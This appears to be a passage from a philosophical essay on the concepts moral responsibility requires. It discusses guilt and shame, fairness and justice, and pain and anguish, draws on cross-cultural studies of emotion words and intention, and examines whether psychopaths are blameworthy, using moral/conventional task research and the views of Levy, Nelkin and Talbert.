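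The psychologist June Tangney similarly holds that guilt is about an act ("I did a bad thing") and shame is about the whole self ("I am a bad person"). In her questionnaires, people read about everyday mishaps and say how they would probably react. Those who give many guilty answers also tend to empathise with others and make amends, while those who give many ashamed answers tend to hide or get angry. Critics object that the questionnaires partly build in this result, because many of the guilty answers already describe wanting to put things right. Ilona de Hooge and colleagues also found that shame made some people more cooperative towards partners who knew about their failure. And the emotions don't divide neatly between acts and selves, since a man can be ashamed of a single cowardly act.

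Portmore, in *Desert, Control, and Moral Responsibility*, connects shame and guilt with Watson's two senses of responsibility. He imagines a professor who calls on several men but no women during a three-hour seminar, although just as many women have their hands up. Suppose this shows that he is a misogynist. If he realizes it, he can be ashamed of his character, and his students can feel disdain for him, which is blame in the sense of attributability. He has also violated a legitimate demand, since the women were entitled to a chance to speak. He can feel guilty about that, and they can resent it, which is blame in the sense of accountability.

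Portmore thinks that shame can be fitting even if the professor could not have avoided becoming a misogynist, but that guilt cannot. Although both emotions are unpleasant, he thinks they represent different things, and that an emotion is fitting if it represents things accurately. To someone who feels guilty, it seems that he deserves this very unpleasantness for having violated a legitimate demand. Nobody deserves unpleasantness that he had no chance to avoid, so guilt about something unavoidable is always inaccurate. Shame does not represent its unpleasantness as deserved, so it can be accurate even about something unavoidable.

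Portmore supports this account by noting that something seems wrong with taking a pill to get rid of fitting guilt, but not with taking one for a headache or for fitting fear. He also argues that guilt should end. It will always be true that the professor ignored the women, but after enough self-reproach he no longer deserves to feel bad about it. The pill argument is the less convincing of the two. Most of us would also think worse of the professor if he took a pill to stop being ashamed of his misogyny, so the pill example may not show anything special about guilt.

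The two emotions do at least lead people to respond differently to those they have wronged. Dill and Darwall, in *Moral Psychology as Accountability*, say that someone who feels shame internalises other people's contempt, whereas someone who feels guilt accepts that the demand behind their blame was legitimate. On their account, someone who holds himself accountable admits that he did wrong, blames himself and adopts the standard he broke. Often he also apologises, makes amends and accepts a punishment. If the professor felt only shame, he might cancel next week's seminar because he could not face anyone, and the women would still not get their turn.

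Suppose the professor has only one concept for guilt and shame, something like "feeling bad about oneself". One of the women complains to him. If he takes every complaint as an expression of contempt, he may tell her about all the women he has helped over the years, when she only wanted to speak. To answer her properly, he has to distinguish the judgment "you did something wrong" from the judgment "you are a bad man", but he can do this without distinguishing the emotions that go with them. Even feeling guilty may not require a concept of blameworthiness. Portmore thinks it requires only concepts of merit, desert, demands and goodness, and that children already have these.

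If responsible people must distinguish guilt from shame, it is also hard to see why they need not distinguish guilt from remorse. Fetterolf (2014), in *Remorse*, argues that philosophers have neglected remorse, which has a special connection with the people one has harmed. The professor might feel guilty about breaking the university's rules on equal treatment without thinking about the women themselves. Whether he feels guilt or remorse probably matters more to them than whether he feels guilt or shame. Yet we do not treat a failure to notice the difference between guilt and remorse as an excuse for wrongdoing.

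### Fairness and justice

John Broome's *Fairness* (1990) explains fairness in terms of claims. A claim is a reason why we owe something to a person, not merely a reason why it would be good if she had it. Fairness requires us to satisfy people's claims in proportion to their strength, so it depends on how each person does compared with the others. If two patients have equal claims to a single dose of medicine, drawing lots is fairer than simply giving it to one of them. Throwing the medicine away would also be fair, but it would be a bad idea, and Broome accepts that other considerations can outweigh fairness.

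Justice, understood as people's receiving what they are due, is not always comparative. Suppose a restaurant owner owes two cooks a month's wages each and pays neither, although he has the money. This is fair in Broome's sense, because he has treated their equal claims equally, but it is unjust. (The cooks would probably call it unfair as well, since the everyday word is broader than Broome's concept.)

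The reverse happens in the parable of the vineyard in Matthew's Gospel. A landowner hires some men at dawn for a denarius, a normal day's pay, and others later in the day, the last of them an hour before work stops. In the evening he pays everyone a denarius. When the men hired at dawn complain, he replies that they got what they had agreed to. If that is all he owes them, he does them no injustice. But he treats the latecomers' weaker claims much more generously than theirs, which is unfair by Broome's standard. Someone who thinks justice requires equal pay for equal work will say he is also unjust, and on that view fairness is part of justice.

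In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls holds that the principles of justice are those that free and equal people would choose in a fair situation, in which nobody knew their own class or talents. He calls this theory "justice as fairness", but he warns that the name does not mean that justice and fairness are the same concept, any more than "poetry as metaphor" would mean that poetry and metaphor are.

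Readers of Rawls need to distinguish fairness from justice, but most people do not. The Keywords Project quotes a 2010 speech in which David Cameron, then the British prime minister, said, "Fairness means giving people what they deserve". That is close to a traditional definition of justice, but defining fairness this way did not make Cameron any less responsible for his policies.

Still, someone who lacked one of the concepts would not understand certain complaints. If the restaurant owner thought only in comparative terms, he might think "I treated you both the same" was a good answer to the cooks. If the landowner thought only about what he owed each man, he would not understand why the men who had worked since dawn were grumbling. Each might have some excuse for the wrong he could not see, but it would not excuse him for robbing or beating anybody.

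### Pain and mental anguish

Anguish depends on belief in a way that physical pain does not. If someone pushes Vera down the stairs, her wrist will hurt whatever she believes about it. The rumour hurts because she believes that her colleagues have heard it and are picturing her in the stairwell. It hurts more if she remembers being a laughing-stock at school, and still more if she expects next week to be the same. If the rumour had spread and died out while she was abroad, and she had never heard of it, it would have wronged her without causing her any anguish. Unlike the pain of a broken wrist, anguish can also end when a belief changes. A father who wrongly believes that his son has drowned stops grieving when the boy walks in.

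Hurting someone knowingly usually requires knowing only that things like shoves and burns hurt, but causing anguish knowingly usually requires more. An interrogator who stages a mock execution has to know that the prisoner wants to live, understands what guns do, and does not know that this gun is unloaded. He therefore needs the concept of a false belief and some idea of how things look to the prisoner.

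The line between pain and anguish is not sharp. Fear can make an injection hurt more, and a baby left alone may be very distressed without having any complicated beliefs. A person can also cause anguish on purpose while barely understanding it. A small boy may discover that a certain nickname makes his sister cry, and use it for that reason. He deserves some blame, but less than an older boy who knows that she already hates how she looks and will think about the name all night.

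The distinction between pain and anguish is the most plausible of the three to require, at least of people we blame for causing anguish. Like the office agent, someone who cannot recognise anguish is missing a reason not to cause it. By contrast, the difference between guilt and shame mostly concerns how a wrongdoer feels afterwards.

But even people who understand both pain and anguish may overlook other psychological harms. Morton, in *damage, flourishing, and two sides of morality*, uses "damage" to mean injury to a person's capacity to live a satisfying life. A damaged person may not know it, and some of the harm consists of things she never attempts. Morton believes that cultures all over the world have only very recently come to appreciate how vulnerable people are to such damage. Before then, he believes, decent people condemned rape and child abuse for violating the victim's will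 and causing short-term pain, but did not see the depression and feelings of worthlessness that could follow. He thinks that people still damage one another without realising it, because we are better at imagining what others want and intend than how an experience will affect them years later.

This history is probably too neat. In the *Iliad*, Andromache describes how her husband's death will ruin her life and their son's. But suppose Morton's history is right. If responsibility in general required a concept of psychological damage, almost nobody before the twentieth century would have been responsible for anything. Even if only responsibility for rape required it, earlier rapists would have had an excuse, although they knew that their victims were unwilling and terrified. It is much more reasonable to say that they knew enough to be fully to blame for the rape, and that at most they were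 less to blame for consequences that nobody at the time could have foreseen.

### Languages without the words

A strict list of required concepts might also exempt some people alive today from moral responsibility, because some languages lack separate words for them. The Rarámuri of northern Mexico use one word, *riwérama*, for both shame and guilt. *Emotion without a word* (Breugelmans and Poortinga, 2006) investigated whether the Rarámuri still distinguish the two emotions.

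Interviewers collected 81 descriptions of situations in which Rarámuri people had felt *riwérama*, and descriptions of shame and guilt from villagers in Java, whose language has a word for each. Dutch and Indonesian students then read the usable descriptions, with any emotion words removed, and rated how much shame and guilt they would feel in each situation. Their ratings mostly matched the Javanese villagers' own words, in 82 per cent of the shame cases and 74 per cent of the guilt cases. Breugelmans and Poortinga report that the students expected to feel more guilt than shame in 34 per cent of the Rarámuri situations, so *riwérama* seems to cover both emotions.

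In a second study, 229 Rarámuri imagined themselves in some of these situations and rated how strongly they would have various reactions. Among students in several countries, blushing, hiding and avoiding people's eyes tend to go together, and so do apologising, thinking that one has harmed someone and feeling that one deserves punishment. Breugelmans and Poortinga conclude that the Rarámuri also distinguish the characteristics of shame from those of guilt, although their ratings matched the students' less closely than those of the Javanese did.

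The Rarámuri judged whether they would have harmed somebody, broken a norm or deserved punishment, and a person needs those judgments to answer a complaint. They were therefore doing more than reacting differently to two kinds of situation, which would not show that they had two concepts, since a dog also reacts differently to a stranger and to a thunderstorm. Even if they do not combine these judgments into a single concept of guilt, it is hard to see what they are missing that responsibility requires.

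Other languages group these emotions in ways even less familiar to English speakers. In Makassar, on the Indonesian island of Sulawesi, *siri'* can mean both the shame of a farmer caught diverting his neighbour's water and what the neighbour feels about it. Villagers can still easily tell which of them owes compensation.

A test of vocabulary would not always favor English speakers. *Guilt, Shame and Embarrassment* cites a count of more than 150 Chinese words for varieties of these three emotions, compared with a few dozen at most in English. *Social-functional Characteristics of Chinese Terms Translated as "Shame" or "Guilt"* examines eight common ones and treats how well they correspond to the English words as an open question. A philosopher writing in Chinese could require distinctions that most English speakers don't make.

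Joshua Conrad Jackson, Joseph Watts and colleagues made a much larger comparison, summarised in Neuroscience News' *Emotion concepts are not the same worldwide*. They looked at which emotions share a word in each of 2,474 languages and found that the patterns varied considerably but had some structure in common. The psychologist Asifa Majid told Scientific American that the translations in such word lists may be only approximate. Any word list is also limited as evidence because, as Hupka, Lenton and Hutchison point out, people can communicate their emotions effectively without using emotion words.

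The linguist Anna Wierzbicka (2006) argues in *English* that "fair" has no equivalent in any other language. In her analysis, fairness applies to dealings between people bound by the same publicly known rules, whereas justice traditionally involves someone with power over others, such as a king or a judge. Her native Polish has no word for "fair", so her daughters, who grew up in Australia, used the English word when they complained to her in Polish (*to nie fair*). She also thinks that translators hide the difference. The psychologist Jean Piaget asked French-speaking children what was not *juste*, which his English translator rendered as "not fair". The children mentioned lying, stealing and breaking things as well as cheating at games and handing out unequal pieces of cake.

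In one of Wierzbicka's examples, set in Australia, an Aboriginal woman named Ann asks her friend Janet, the storekeeper's wife, to open the shop on a Saturday afternoon because her little girl has been ill and she needs food. Janet refuses because the shop is closed to everyone then and others would want the same favour, but she gives Ann some of her own bread. Ann is unhappy because she regards Janet as a sister, and a sister should have helped. Wierzbicka concludes that Ann's culture has no concept of fairness, but the story does not show this. Ann might understand that the rule is the same for everybody and still think, as many English speakers would, that a sick child and a sister matter more.

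In Language Log's *No word for fair?*, the linguist Mark Liberman questions parts of Wierzbicka's history of the word "fair". She thinks the modern concept developed only in the last few centuries, but he finds "fair play" used figuratively before or around 1500, including in a fable by Robert Henryson in which a wolf asks a sheep whether it calls frightening him fair play. One of Liberman's readers adds that Slovene has a nearly exact equivalent of "fair", *pošten*, and a separate word for "just". A reader's comment is weak evidence, but if it is correct, Slovene alone would refute the claim that "fair" is unique to English.

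Experiments with the ultimatum game suggest that English speakers are not the only people who care about unequal shares. One player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. The economist Bart Wilson, whom Language Log quotes, says that average offers range from 26 to 48 per cent around the world, but that changing the procedure within the United States produces nearly as wide a range, from 28 to 44 per cent, so the differences between countries may have nothing to do with language. The game does not show that the players have Broome's concept or any other precise idea of fairness, since someone might refuse a low offer simply because it is insulting.

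### Shame in ancient Greece

The classicist E. R. Dodds, in *The Greeks and the Irrational* (1951), described the society of Homer's poems as a "shame culture", a term he took from anthropology. In his view, a Homeric hero most wants public esteem, not a clear conscience. A. W. H. Adkins went further in *Merit and Responsibility* (1960), arguing that Homeric society valued success in war and the defence of one's household so highly that failure was shameful whatever a man had intended. He thought this left little room for moral responsibility as we understand it.

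If Adkins is right, a strict list of required concepts would exempt Achilles and everyone he knew from moral responsibility. But Homer's characters hold one another to account. Agamemnon takes a captive woman from Achilles, with disastrous results for the Greek army. He later says that Zeus clouded his mind, which sounds like an excuse, but he still offers generous compensation. In the *Odyssey*, when Odysseus's enemies get weapons from a storeroom, his son Telemachus says that he alone is at fault because he left the door open, though he did so unintentionally.

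Bernard Williams uses both episodes in *Shame and Necessity* (1993) to argue that the Greeks had the basic materials of responsibility. They recognised that people cause things, intentionally or not, that their state of mind can be abnormal, and that they may have to make up for what they did. Societies combine these ideas in different ways, and Williams denies that there is one correct way. He also argues that Greek shame was more than a fear of being seen, since people imagined the reactions of someone whose judgment they respected. The princess Nausicaa, for example, worries that people will gossip if she walks into town with Odysseus, but adds that she too would disapprove of a girl who did that.

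I find Williams more convincing than Adkins. Telemachus has no Kantian theory of morality, but he knows what he did, knows he did not mean to do it, and does not let anyone else take the blame. Calling what he feels shame would not make him less able to answer his father.

G. E. M. Anscombe's *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958) poses a deeper challenge, because it concerns wrongdoing itself. She argued that moral obligation and moral wrong are leftovers from a time when people thought of morality as God's law, and that Aristotle had no such concepts. Ingram replies that people far removed from Christianity feel guilt, and that nobody can feel guilty without thinking she has violated an obligation. This assumes that they feel guilt rather than shame, and which of the two the Greeks felt is in dispute. A simpler reply is that Achilles can complain that Agamemnon has wronged him without the idea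 of a divine law. If "wrong" means only what someone can fittingly complain about, the Greeks had the concept long before Christianity.

### Intention in ten societies

People in different societies may also differ about which excuses to accept. For *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (2016), Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues read short stories to 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale societies of foragers, herders or farmers, and the others were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a village in Ukraine. In the stories, someone hit a person, poisoned a well, stole a bag or broke a food taboo. In some versions he did it on purpose, and in others by accident. In still others, participants learned only whether he had a motive. They judged on five-point scales how bad the act was, whether he should be punished or rewarded, and what others would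 think of him.

Across all ten societies, the odds of a harsher judgment were about five times as high when the act was intentional or the person had a motive. The effect was largest for theft (about 20 times), large for poisoning (7 times), and small and not quite statistically significant for food taboos (1.5 times). Among the societies, it was largest in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and there was no significant overall effect among the Himba of Namibia or on Yasawa, an island in Fiji. Barrett and colleagues mention that some Pacific societies discourage speculating about others' reasons for acting, which may be relevant to Yasawa.

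The Yasawans gave much the same mild answer to every story. In Cognition and Culture's *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, the anthropologist Dan Sperber suggests that they may have thought it polite or proper to point to the middle of the scale. He also notes that the thief and his victim were strangers, which is unusual on an island where nearly everyone knows everyone else. Clark Barrett replied that differences in how people interpreted the stories might account for some or even all of the variation.

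Other results from the same study make it unlikely that the Yasawans were pointing to the middle of the scale throughout. Like people in virtually every society, they judged a man less harshly when the story said he hit someone in self-defence, or to reach a bucket and put out a fire. They therefore used the scale to express at least some excuses and justifications. But they did not treat insanity as mitigating, or an honest mistake, such as hitting someone to break up a fight that turned out to be a game. People in Los Angeles treated both as strongly mitigating.

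The findings fit the view that responsible people everywhere have some concept of an excuse, but they do not support a more detailed list of concepts they all share. If a responsible person had to accept that honest mistakes excuse, the Yasawans might not count as responsible. People in every society studied judged a man no less harshly when he sincerely believed that hitting a weak person would toughen that person up and was praiseworthy. This gives some support to the view that moral ignorance does not excuse, though the man in the story was mistaken about what is right rather than missing a moral concept.

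### The objection that a strict list exempts whole peoples

The cases above suggest a simple argument against the strict list:

(1) A person is morally responsible only if she distinguishes guilt from shame and fairness from justice.

(2) Some peoples do not make these distinctions.

(3) So nobody among those peoples is morally responsible for anything.

Hardly anyone could accept (3). It would mean taking what Strawson calls the objective attitude towards an entire people, and regarding them as something to manage or train. Nobody could then blame a Rarámuri woman, praise her for her generosity or take an apology from her seriously. (3) could be insulting and still be true, but the Rarámuri complain, make excuses, apologise and pay compensation, and this is much better evidence about whether they are responsible than the list of words in their language.

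Defenders of the list can deny (2), because people can have a concept without a word for it. English has one word, "uncle", for a mother's brother and a father's brother, but English speakers know the difference. The Rarámuri study is good evidence that something similar is true of shame and guilt. But defenders need the reply to hold for every society that has ever existed. Otherwise, anthropologists could find a society that lacked one of the concepts on the list, and defenders would have to conclude that nobody in it had ever been to blame for anything.

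Defenders can make this less likely by lowering the standard. They might say that a person distinguishes guilt from shame as long as she sometimes apologises and sometimes hides her face. Almost everybody would then pass, but the list would no longer require much more than an understanding of wrongdoing, excuses and amends.

It seems better to give up (1) and require the finer concepts only for particular wrongs. If Ann has no idea of a rule that is the same for everyone, she might have some excuse for persuading Janet to open the shop just for her, which would be unfair to the other customers. But she would have no excuse for stealing the bread. Janet may need a similar excuse, because if she has no idea what a sister owes in Ann's community, she does not know how badly she has let her friend down.

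## Psychopathy: whether knowing the moral rules is enough

Ann and Janet may each have missed something the other took for granted, but both cared about other people. Psychopaths are a harder case, because they seem to know the moral rules about as well as anyone but to care very little about the people the rules protect. If psychopaths are responsible for what they do, knowing the rules may be enough for moral responsibility.

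According to *Moral responsibility in psychopathy* (Ramplin and Ayob, 2017), clinicians identify psychopaths by rating people on the 20 items of the Psychopathy Checklist, devised by the psychologist Robert Hare. They base the ratings on an interview and the person's case history. The items cover traits such as superficial charm, impulsiveness and lack of remorse, as well as behaviour such as repeated offending. Psychopathy comes in degrees, but there is a conventional threshold for classing someone as a psychopath. Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, says psychopaths make up less than 1 per cent of the population but commit a very large share of violent crime.

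Philosophers often contrast psychopaths with people who have delusions or addictions. A man who attacks a stranger because he thinks the stranger is a demon does not understand what he is doing, and an addict may find it very hard to stop. Psychopaths do not seem to have either excuse. Ramplin and Ayob invent a patient who, as a teenager, quarrelled with his brother, then took the collar off his brother's dog and let the dog out. He must have known that a dog without a collar is less likely to come home, and that his brother would be more upset if it never did. If he is not to blame, the most likely reason is that he did not understand why this was wrong.

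### Duff's comparison with colour blindness

The philosopher Antony Duff, who first wrote about psychopaths in 1977, argues that psychopaths are not responsible because they are blind to moral reasons. As Ramplin and Ayob explain his comparison, psychopaths lack what they would need to take part in moral life, much as colour-blind people lack what they would need to take a full part in talk about colours. The patient can describe what he did in factual terms, as letting out a dog that his brother loved, but on Duff's view he cannot see it as a betrayal or as something his brother could fairly complain about. Telling him that he should have controlled himself would be no use, because he could see no point in doing so.

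Hare uses colour blindness to explain how psychopaths pass for normal. In a passage quoted in *Psychopathy as moral blindness* (Larsen, 2020), he describes a colour-blind driver who has learned that the stop signal is at the top of the traffic light. When the driver says he stopped at the red light, he means the top light. He will manage well until he comes to a town that mounts its traffic lights sideways. Similarly, a psychopath who has memorised that lying, hitting and stealing are wrong may sound like everyone else until somebody asks him about an act he has not memorised a rule for.

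But colour blindness is not usually an excuse for hurting people. If a colour-blind electrician guesses which wire is live and electrocutes a customer, he is to blame, because he knew that other people could see a difference he couldn't, and he could have asked one of them. The patient has also heard from his parents, teachers and the police that other people mind things he does not. The American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, whose book *The Mask of Sanity* (1941) shaped the modern idea of psychopathy, thought that a psychopath has no way of realising that he does not understand. That seems too strong, since a psychopath must notice how often people are angry with him.

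A better defence of Duff is that the electrician does not want to kill anybody, so he has a reason to ask about the wire, whereas a psychopath may see no reason to find out what he is missing. But then the comparison depends as much on psychopaths' indifference as on their inability to understand.

### The moral/conventional task

Psychologists have tested whether psychopaths can tell moral rules from conventions by telling them stories about children at school. *Moral/conventional transgression distinction and psychopathy in conduct disordered adolescent offenders* (Dolan and Fullam, 2010) lists the eight usual stories. Four are about moral transgressions: a child hits another child, knocks one over, takes another's bag or smashes the school piano. The other four are about breaches of convention: a boy wears a skirt, two children talk in class, a child walks out without permission, and a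 child turns his back on the teacher. After each story, the participant says whether the act was OK, how bad it was on a scale from 1 to 10, why it was bad, and whether it would be OK if the teacher said anybody could do it.

The task has three criteria. People who distinguish moral from conventional transgressions say that the moral ones would be wrong even if the teacher allowed them, that they are more serious, and that they are wrong because of what they do to the victim. Most people can make this distinction from about age three.

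In 1995, the psychologist James Blair gave the task to ten psychopaths and ten other patients in British high-security hospitals. According to Godman and Jefferson (2017), in *On Blaming and Punishing Psychopaths*, the psychopaths were far less likely to mention harm to the victim when explaining why something was wrong, and the teacher's permission made much less difference to their answers. Levy and some other philosophers concluded from this that psychopaths do not see suffering as a special reason to refrain from anything, and so have no more reason not to hurt people than not to park on a double yellow line (Levy 2014, *Psychopaths and blame*).

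However, the psychopaths made a surprising mistake. If they thought that hitting was wrong only because a rule forbade it, they should have said that it would be fine once the teacher allowed it. Instead, they tended to say that even talking in class would still be wrong with the teacher's permission. Blair suggested that they wanted to seem reformed so that they would get out sooner. But the other patients presumably wanted to get out too, and they still thought that children could talk if the teacher didn't mind. So Blair's explanation works only if the psychopaths could not tell which answers would make a good impression. Ishtiyaque Haji, and Manuel Vargas and Shaun Nichols, mention another possibility, that psychopaths regard all rules as moral rules. This fits the answers, but it would make psychopaths unusually scrupulous, which is hard to square with how they behave.

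Dolan and Fullam repeated the task with 115 boys aged 13 to 18 with a conduct disorder in secure care or young offenders' institutions in north-west England. Staff could not see the boys' answers, so the boys may have had less reason to pretend. Forty-five scored high for psychopathic traits, 31 in the middle and 39 low. Under the normal school rules, the three groups were equally good at distinguishing moral from conventional transgressions, although the high scorers found both kinds more acceptable than the low scorers. When the teacher gave permission, the high scorers distinguished less sharply than the middle group. Dolan and Fullam consider their results only a partial replication of the earlier findings.

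Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, changed the task so that nobody could look good by condemning everything. They told 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy that exactly half of the acts on a list were wrong whatever the rules said, and asked which. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did, although those with more of the emotional traits of psychopathy did somewhat worse. Intelligence mattered much more, explaining 54 per cent of the variation by Levy's account. Aharoni and colleagues conclude that there is not enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

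Levy objects that Blair asked his patients what they themselves thought was wrong, whereas Aharoni and colleagues asked prisoners what most people would think was wrong. An anthropologist can say what the people she lives with regard as wrong without agreeing with any of it. Aharoni and colleagues also told the prisoners how many acts belonged in each group, which made the sorting easier. Levy predicts that if psychopaths had no reason to pretend, they would deny that some moral rules apply to them.

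In a later experiment, American online workers judged moral dilemmas instead of school stories. Some said whether they personally found an action acceptable, and others said whether society would. According to *Beyond Trolleyology*, the results suggest that people with more psychopathic traits differ from others both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's. This supports Levy's point that these are different questions, but it also suggests that psychopaths are not quite like the anthropologist, who gets the local rules right.

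Psychopaths' understanding may also depend on the kind of harm. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* points out that standard dilemmas test abstract principles and do not isolate judgments about causing distress. The researchers asked community volunteers separately about frightening people and about injuring them, and found that psychopathic traits affected judgments about causing fear. So a person might do well on questions about hitting and still fail to see what is wrong with a threatening phone call.

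### Why the task does not test moral understanding

Even a perfect score on the moral/conventional task would not show that someone understands morality, because rules often meet some of the three criteria but not others. Levy's example is pinching someone, which hurts but is probably less serious than blocking a motorway entrance in rush hour. The rule against punching people is a moral rule, yet boxers may punch each other because they have waived their right not to be punched. David Shoemaker concludes that moral rules also depend on authority, but that of the person who would be harmed. On this view, the teacher cannot permit one child to pull another's hair because the hair is not the teacher's.

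Ordinary people do not always follow the three criteria either. Godman and Jefferson describe an online survey in which Kelly and colleagues used examples other than the usual ones. In a significant number of cases, participants' verdicts depended on whether someone in authority had allowed the act, even though it clearly harmed somebody. The survey is not decisive, because in some examples the harm served a further purpose or was a response to something the victim had done. But it suggests that a psychopath could fail the task by answering the way many other people would answer about different stories.

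Being independent of authority is not unique to morality, either. A teacher cannot make a cold radiator hot by saying that it is. Levy argues that, for much the same reason, hitting stays wrong when the teacher allows it, since its wrongness depends partly on the distress it causes, which the teacher's permission does not remove. Some religious people also believe that all of morality depends on an authority, because acts are right or wrong only if God commands or forbids them, but it would be absurd to say that these people have no moral concepts.

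The task also covers only part of morality. Levy reports that on questionnaires about five areas of moral concern, psychopaths score lower than other people on harm and fairness, but at or near normal levels on authority, loyalty and purity. Jonathan Glover got a somewhat different impression when he interviewed psychopathic patients in a high-security hospital. According to Ramplin and Ayob, he found that they had a morality of fairness and rights, though it did not come from empathy. A man who is furious because another patient got a bigger dinner has some concept of fairness, so he could not excuse later taking somebody else's dinner by saying he lacked that concept.

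### Levy's arguments from content

Levy thinks there are grounds for blaming psychopaths less even if they have moral knowledge. He argues that blame should depend on an action's moral content, which is determined by what the agent intends and which facts she is aware of and considers possibly relevant. Suppose three people pass a drowning man. A woman who stops because he needs help is responding to a moral reason. A man who knows he ought to stop but hurries on to a meeting is ignoring one. The third person does not see the drowning as a reason to do anything, so her action has the least moral content, and on Levy's view she deserves less blame than the man with the meeting.

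He argues that psychopathic violence is usually of this last kind. A psychopath may know that he is causing distress and deliberately ignore it, but he does not ignore it *as a moral reason*, because he has never grasped what is so bad about distress. He cannot intend the kind of harm that most people would intend if they did the same thing.

To support this, Levy imagines a psychopath who doesn't bother to help hunt escaped slaves in a society where everyone must. He is not to blame for this, but unlike Huckleberry Finn he deserves no credit either, because the slaves' interests played no part in his decision. Levy says that if the psychopath breaks a genuine moral rule instead, the situation is the same from the psychopath's point of view, because he again sees only a rule that other people take seriously.

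But the two situations do not look quite the same to him. When he stays at home during the slave hunt, nobody is suffering in front of him. When he beats a man up, he can see the man bleeding and hear the man asking him to stop. This is a moral reason to stop, even if he does not think of it as one, and he carries on despite knowing about it.

Levy's other argument, mentioned earlier, concerns harm to persons. In full, it runs:

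(1) Harming a person is a distinctive kind of harm because it interferes with the plans by which she shapes her life.

(2) An agent can intend this kind of harm only if it understands what it is to have such plans.

(3) Understanding this requires mental time travel, the ability to relive one's past and imagine one's future from the inside.

(4) Some psychopaths are bad at mental time travel.

(5) So these psychopaths cannot fully intend to harm a person as a person, and they deserve less blame when they do harm one.

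Some evidence supports (4). One of the prisoners Hare interviewed intended to become a chef, a surgeon, a pilot and an architect, although he was qualified for none of these jobs. Another said he felt no worse about the people he had harmed than about squashing a bug. Two studies found that psychopaths remember emotional material less well than other people, but Levy accepts that this may be because the material moves them less rather than because their memory is poor. In another study, people who felt stuck in the present recalled their own lives less well and tended to be more callous and manipulative, but the study did not test psychopaths. Levy also admits that some psychopaths have successful careers, which take planning, so the argument may not excuse those psychopaths.

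Godman and Jefferson reply that psychopaths who resent harm to themselves should be able to understand that others can suffer the same harm. Suppose the would-be pilot complains that prison has ruined his chances of flying. He is wrong about his chances, but he knows what it is to have a plan ruined. By the generality constraint, if he can also think about the man he stabbed, he can think that the stabbing ruined that man's plans.

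(3) is doubtful too. After a motorcycle accident, a Canadian known as K.C. could not relive his past or picture his future, but he did as well as other people on tests of understanding what others think and feel. If he had robbed someone, it would be odd to say he could not have intended to harm a person.

Psychopaths might also deserve blame even if they do not fully understand the harm they do. Blair, and Vargas and Nichols, suggest that it may be enough to know that an act is against the rules. A man who knows that murder carries a life sentence cannot claim not to know that people object to it. But this knowledge mainly makes him responsible for disobedience. If someone really saw the rule against stabbing as no different from a rule against wearing brown shoes with a black suit, blaming them for breaking the rule would miss most of what was wrong with the stabbing.

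The patient is unlikely to have seen his brother's dog in that way. If he let it out because losing it would hurt his brother, he knew he was doing more than breaking a rule. Others therefore argue that disregard for other people is enough for blame, as quality-of-will theories imply. They need to show that someone without moral understanding can have the relevant kind of disregard.

### Whether psychopaths can be cruel

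Dana Nelkin argues that psychopaths cannot be cruel and so are not to blame. Talbert (2021), in *Psychopaths and Symmetry*, replies that they can be cruel, or close enough to it for blame to be fitting. Both discuss an idealised psychopath, who reasons well in general but cannot see another person's pain as a reason not to hurt her. Watson takes a position between theirs, on which cruelty is attributable to psychopaths but they are not accountable for it, because they cannot take part in the mutual recognition that moral demands presuppose.

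According to Nelkin, a psychopath fails to respect people but does not disrespect them. She borrows Watson's example of Psychlops, a simple creature that acts only on judgments about what tastes good. If it eats me, its behaviour implies the judgment that my death does not matter, but it is ferocious rather than malicious. Nelkin doubts that a psychopath who judges that my pain is no reason to stop shows any more ill will than Psychlops does.

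Talbert answers that psychopaths are much more like ordinary wrongdoers than like Psychlops. They weigh reasons, live among colleagues and relatives, and can oppose what someone wants just because she wants it. Psychlops would have eaten the dog, and could never have thought of removing its collar.

Nelkin also argues from a symmetry between kindness and cruelty. She imagines a man who enjoys beer, cigarettes, car chases and seeing other people have a good time. He may give people pleasure because he likes to watch it, but he does not see their interests as reasons to do anything. Nelkin says he is not kind, because he does nothing for anyone else's sake. She thinks that if this is right, someone who enjoys causing pain but cannot understand his victim's moral standing is not cruel either.

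Talbert suspects that the beer and the car chases make this man seem less attractive than he should. If he preferred opera and a glass of wine, and enjoyed giving other people things that helped them flourish, we would probably feel something like gratitude. We still thank a stranger who does us a favour and says it was a pleasure, even when we believe him.

The symmetry is also doubtful. A man who helps me only because he likes to see people smile may lose interest when I stop smiling, so we can reasonably doubt that he is kind. But a torturer who hurts people only because he enjoys their screams seems about as cruel as anyone could be. If we learned that he had also considered his victims' moral standing and dismissed it, we would not think him much crueller.

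Talbert's best argument compares a psychopath with an ordinary thoughtless person. Suppose two men each knowingly injure me to get something they want, and neither stops to ask whether this is justified. One is a psychopath. The other would have been able to see that it was wrong if he had thought about it. Nelkin would seriously blame only the second man. But he did not see that it was wrong, so he, like the psychopath, did not reject a moral claim that he understood. If contempt requires understanding a claim and rejecting it, then an unused ability to understand it is not enough, and many ordinary thoughtless people would escape serious blame.

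This shows that the two men's actions may express much the same disregard for me. But Nelkin could say, like Wallace, that the unused ability matters because it is unfair to expect people to use abilities they lack. On this view, both men treated me badly, but only the one who had the ability is accountable for it. Watson holds a similar view.

Talbert adds that even if resentment strictly requires a target who could have understood, a very similar emotion would still be fitting towards a psychopath. This emotion may be all the patient's brother needs, unless he also wants a sincere apology from the patient.

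### Knowing and appreciating that something is wrong

Criminal lawyers face a version of this problem. Under the traditional English test of insanity, which dates from 1843, courts consider whether a defendant knew that what he was doing was wrong. In many jurisdictions, as Sinnott-Armstrong explains, courts instead consider whether a mental disorder left the defendant unable to *appreciate* that it was wrong, which takes more than knowing that the law or other people forbid it. But statutes and courts haven't made clear what else it takes.

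Sinnott-Armstrong proposes that appreciating a moral rule requires an implicit moral attitude, a quick negative reaction to wrongdoing that a person has without deciding to. In his view, psychopaths can state moral rules but do not appreciate them, because they lack this reaction. Since psychopaths are manipulative and lie a great deal, he thinks asking them cannot establish whether they have it. He relies instead on priming experiments, in which seeing one word affects how a person responds to the next.

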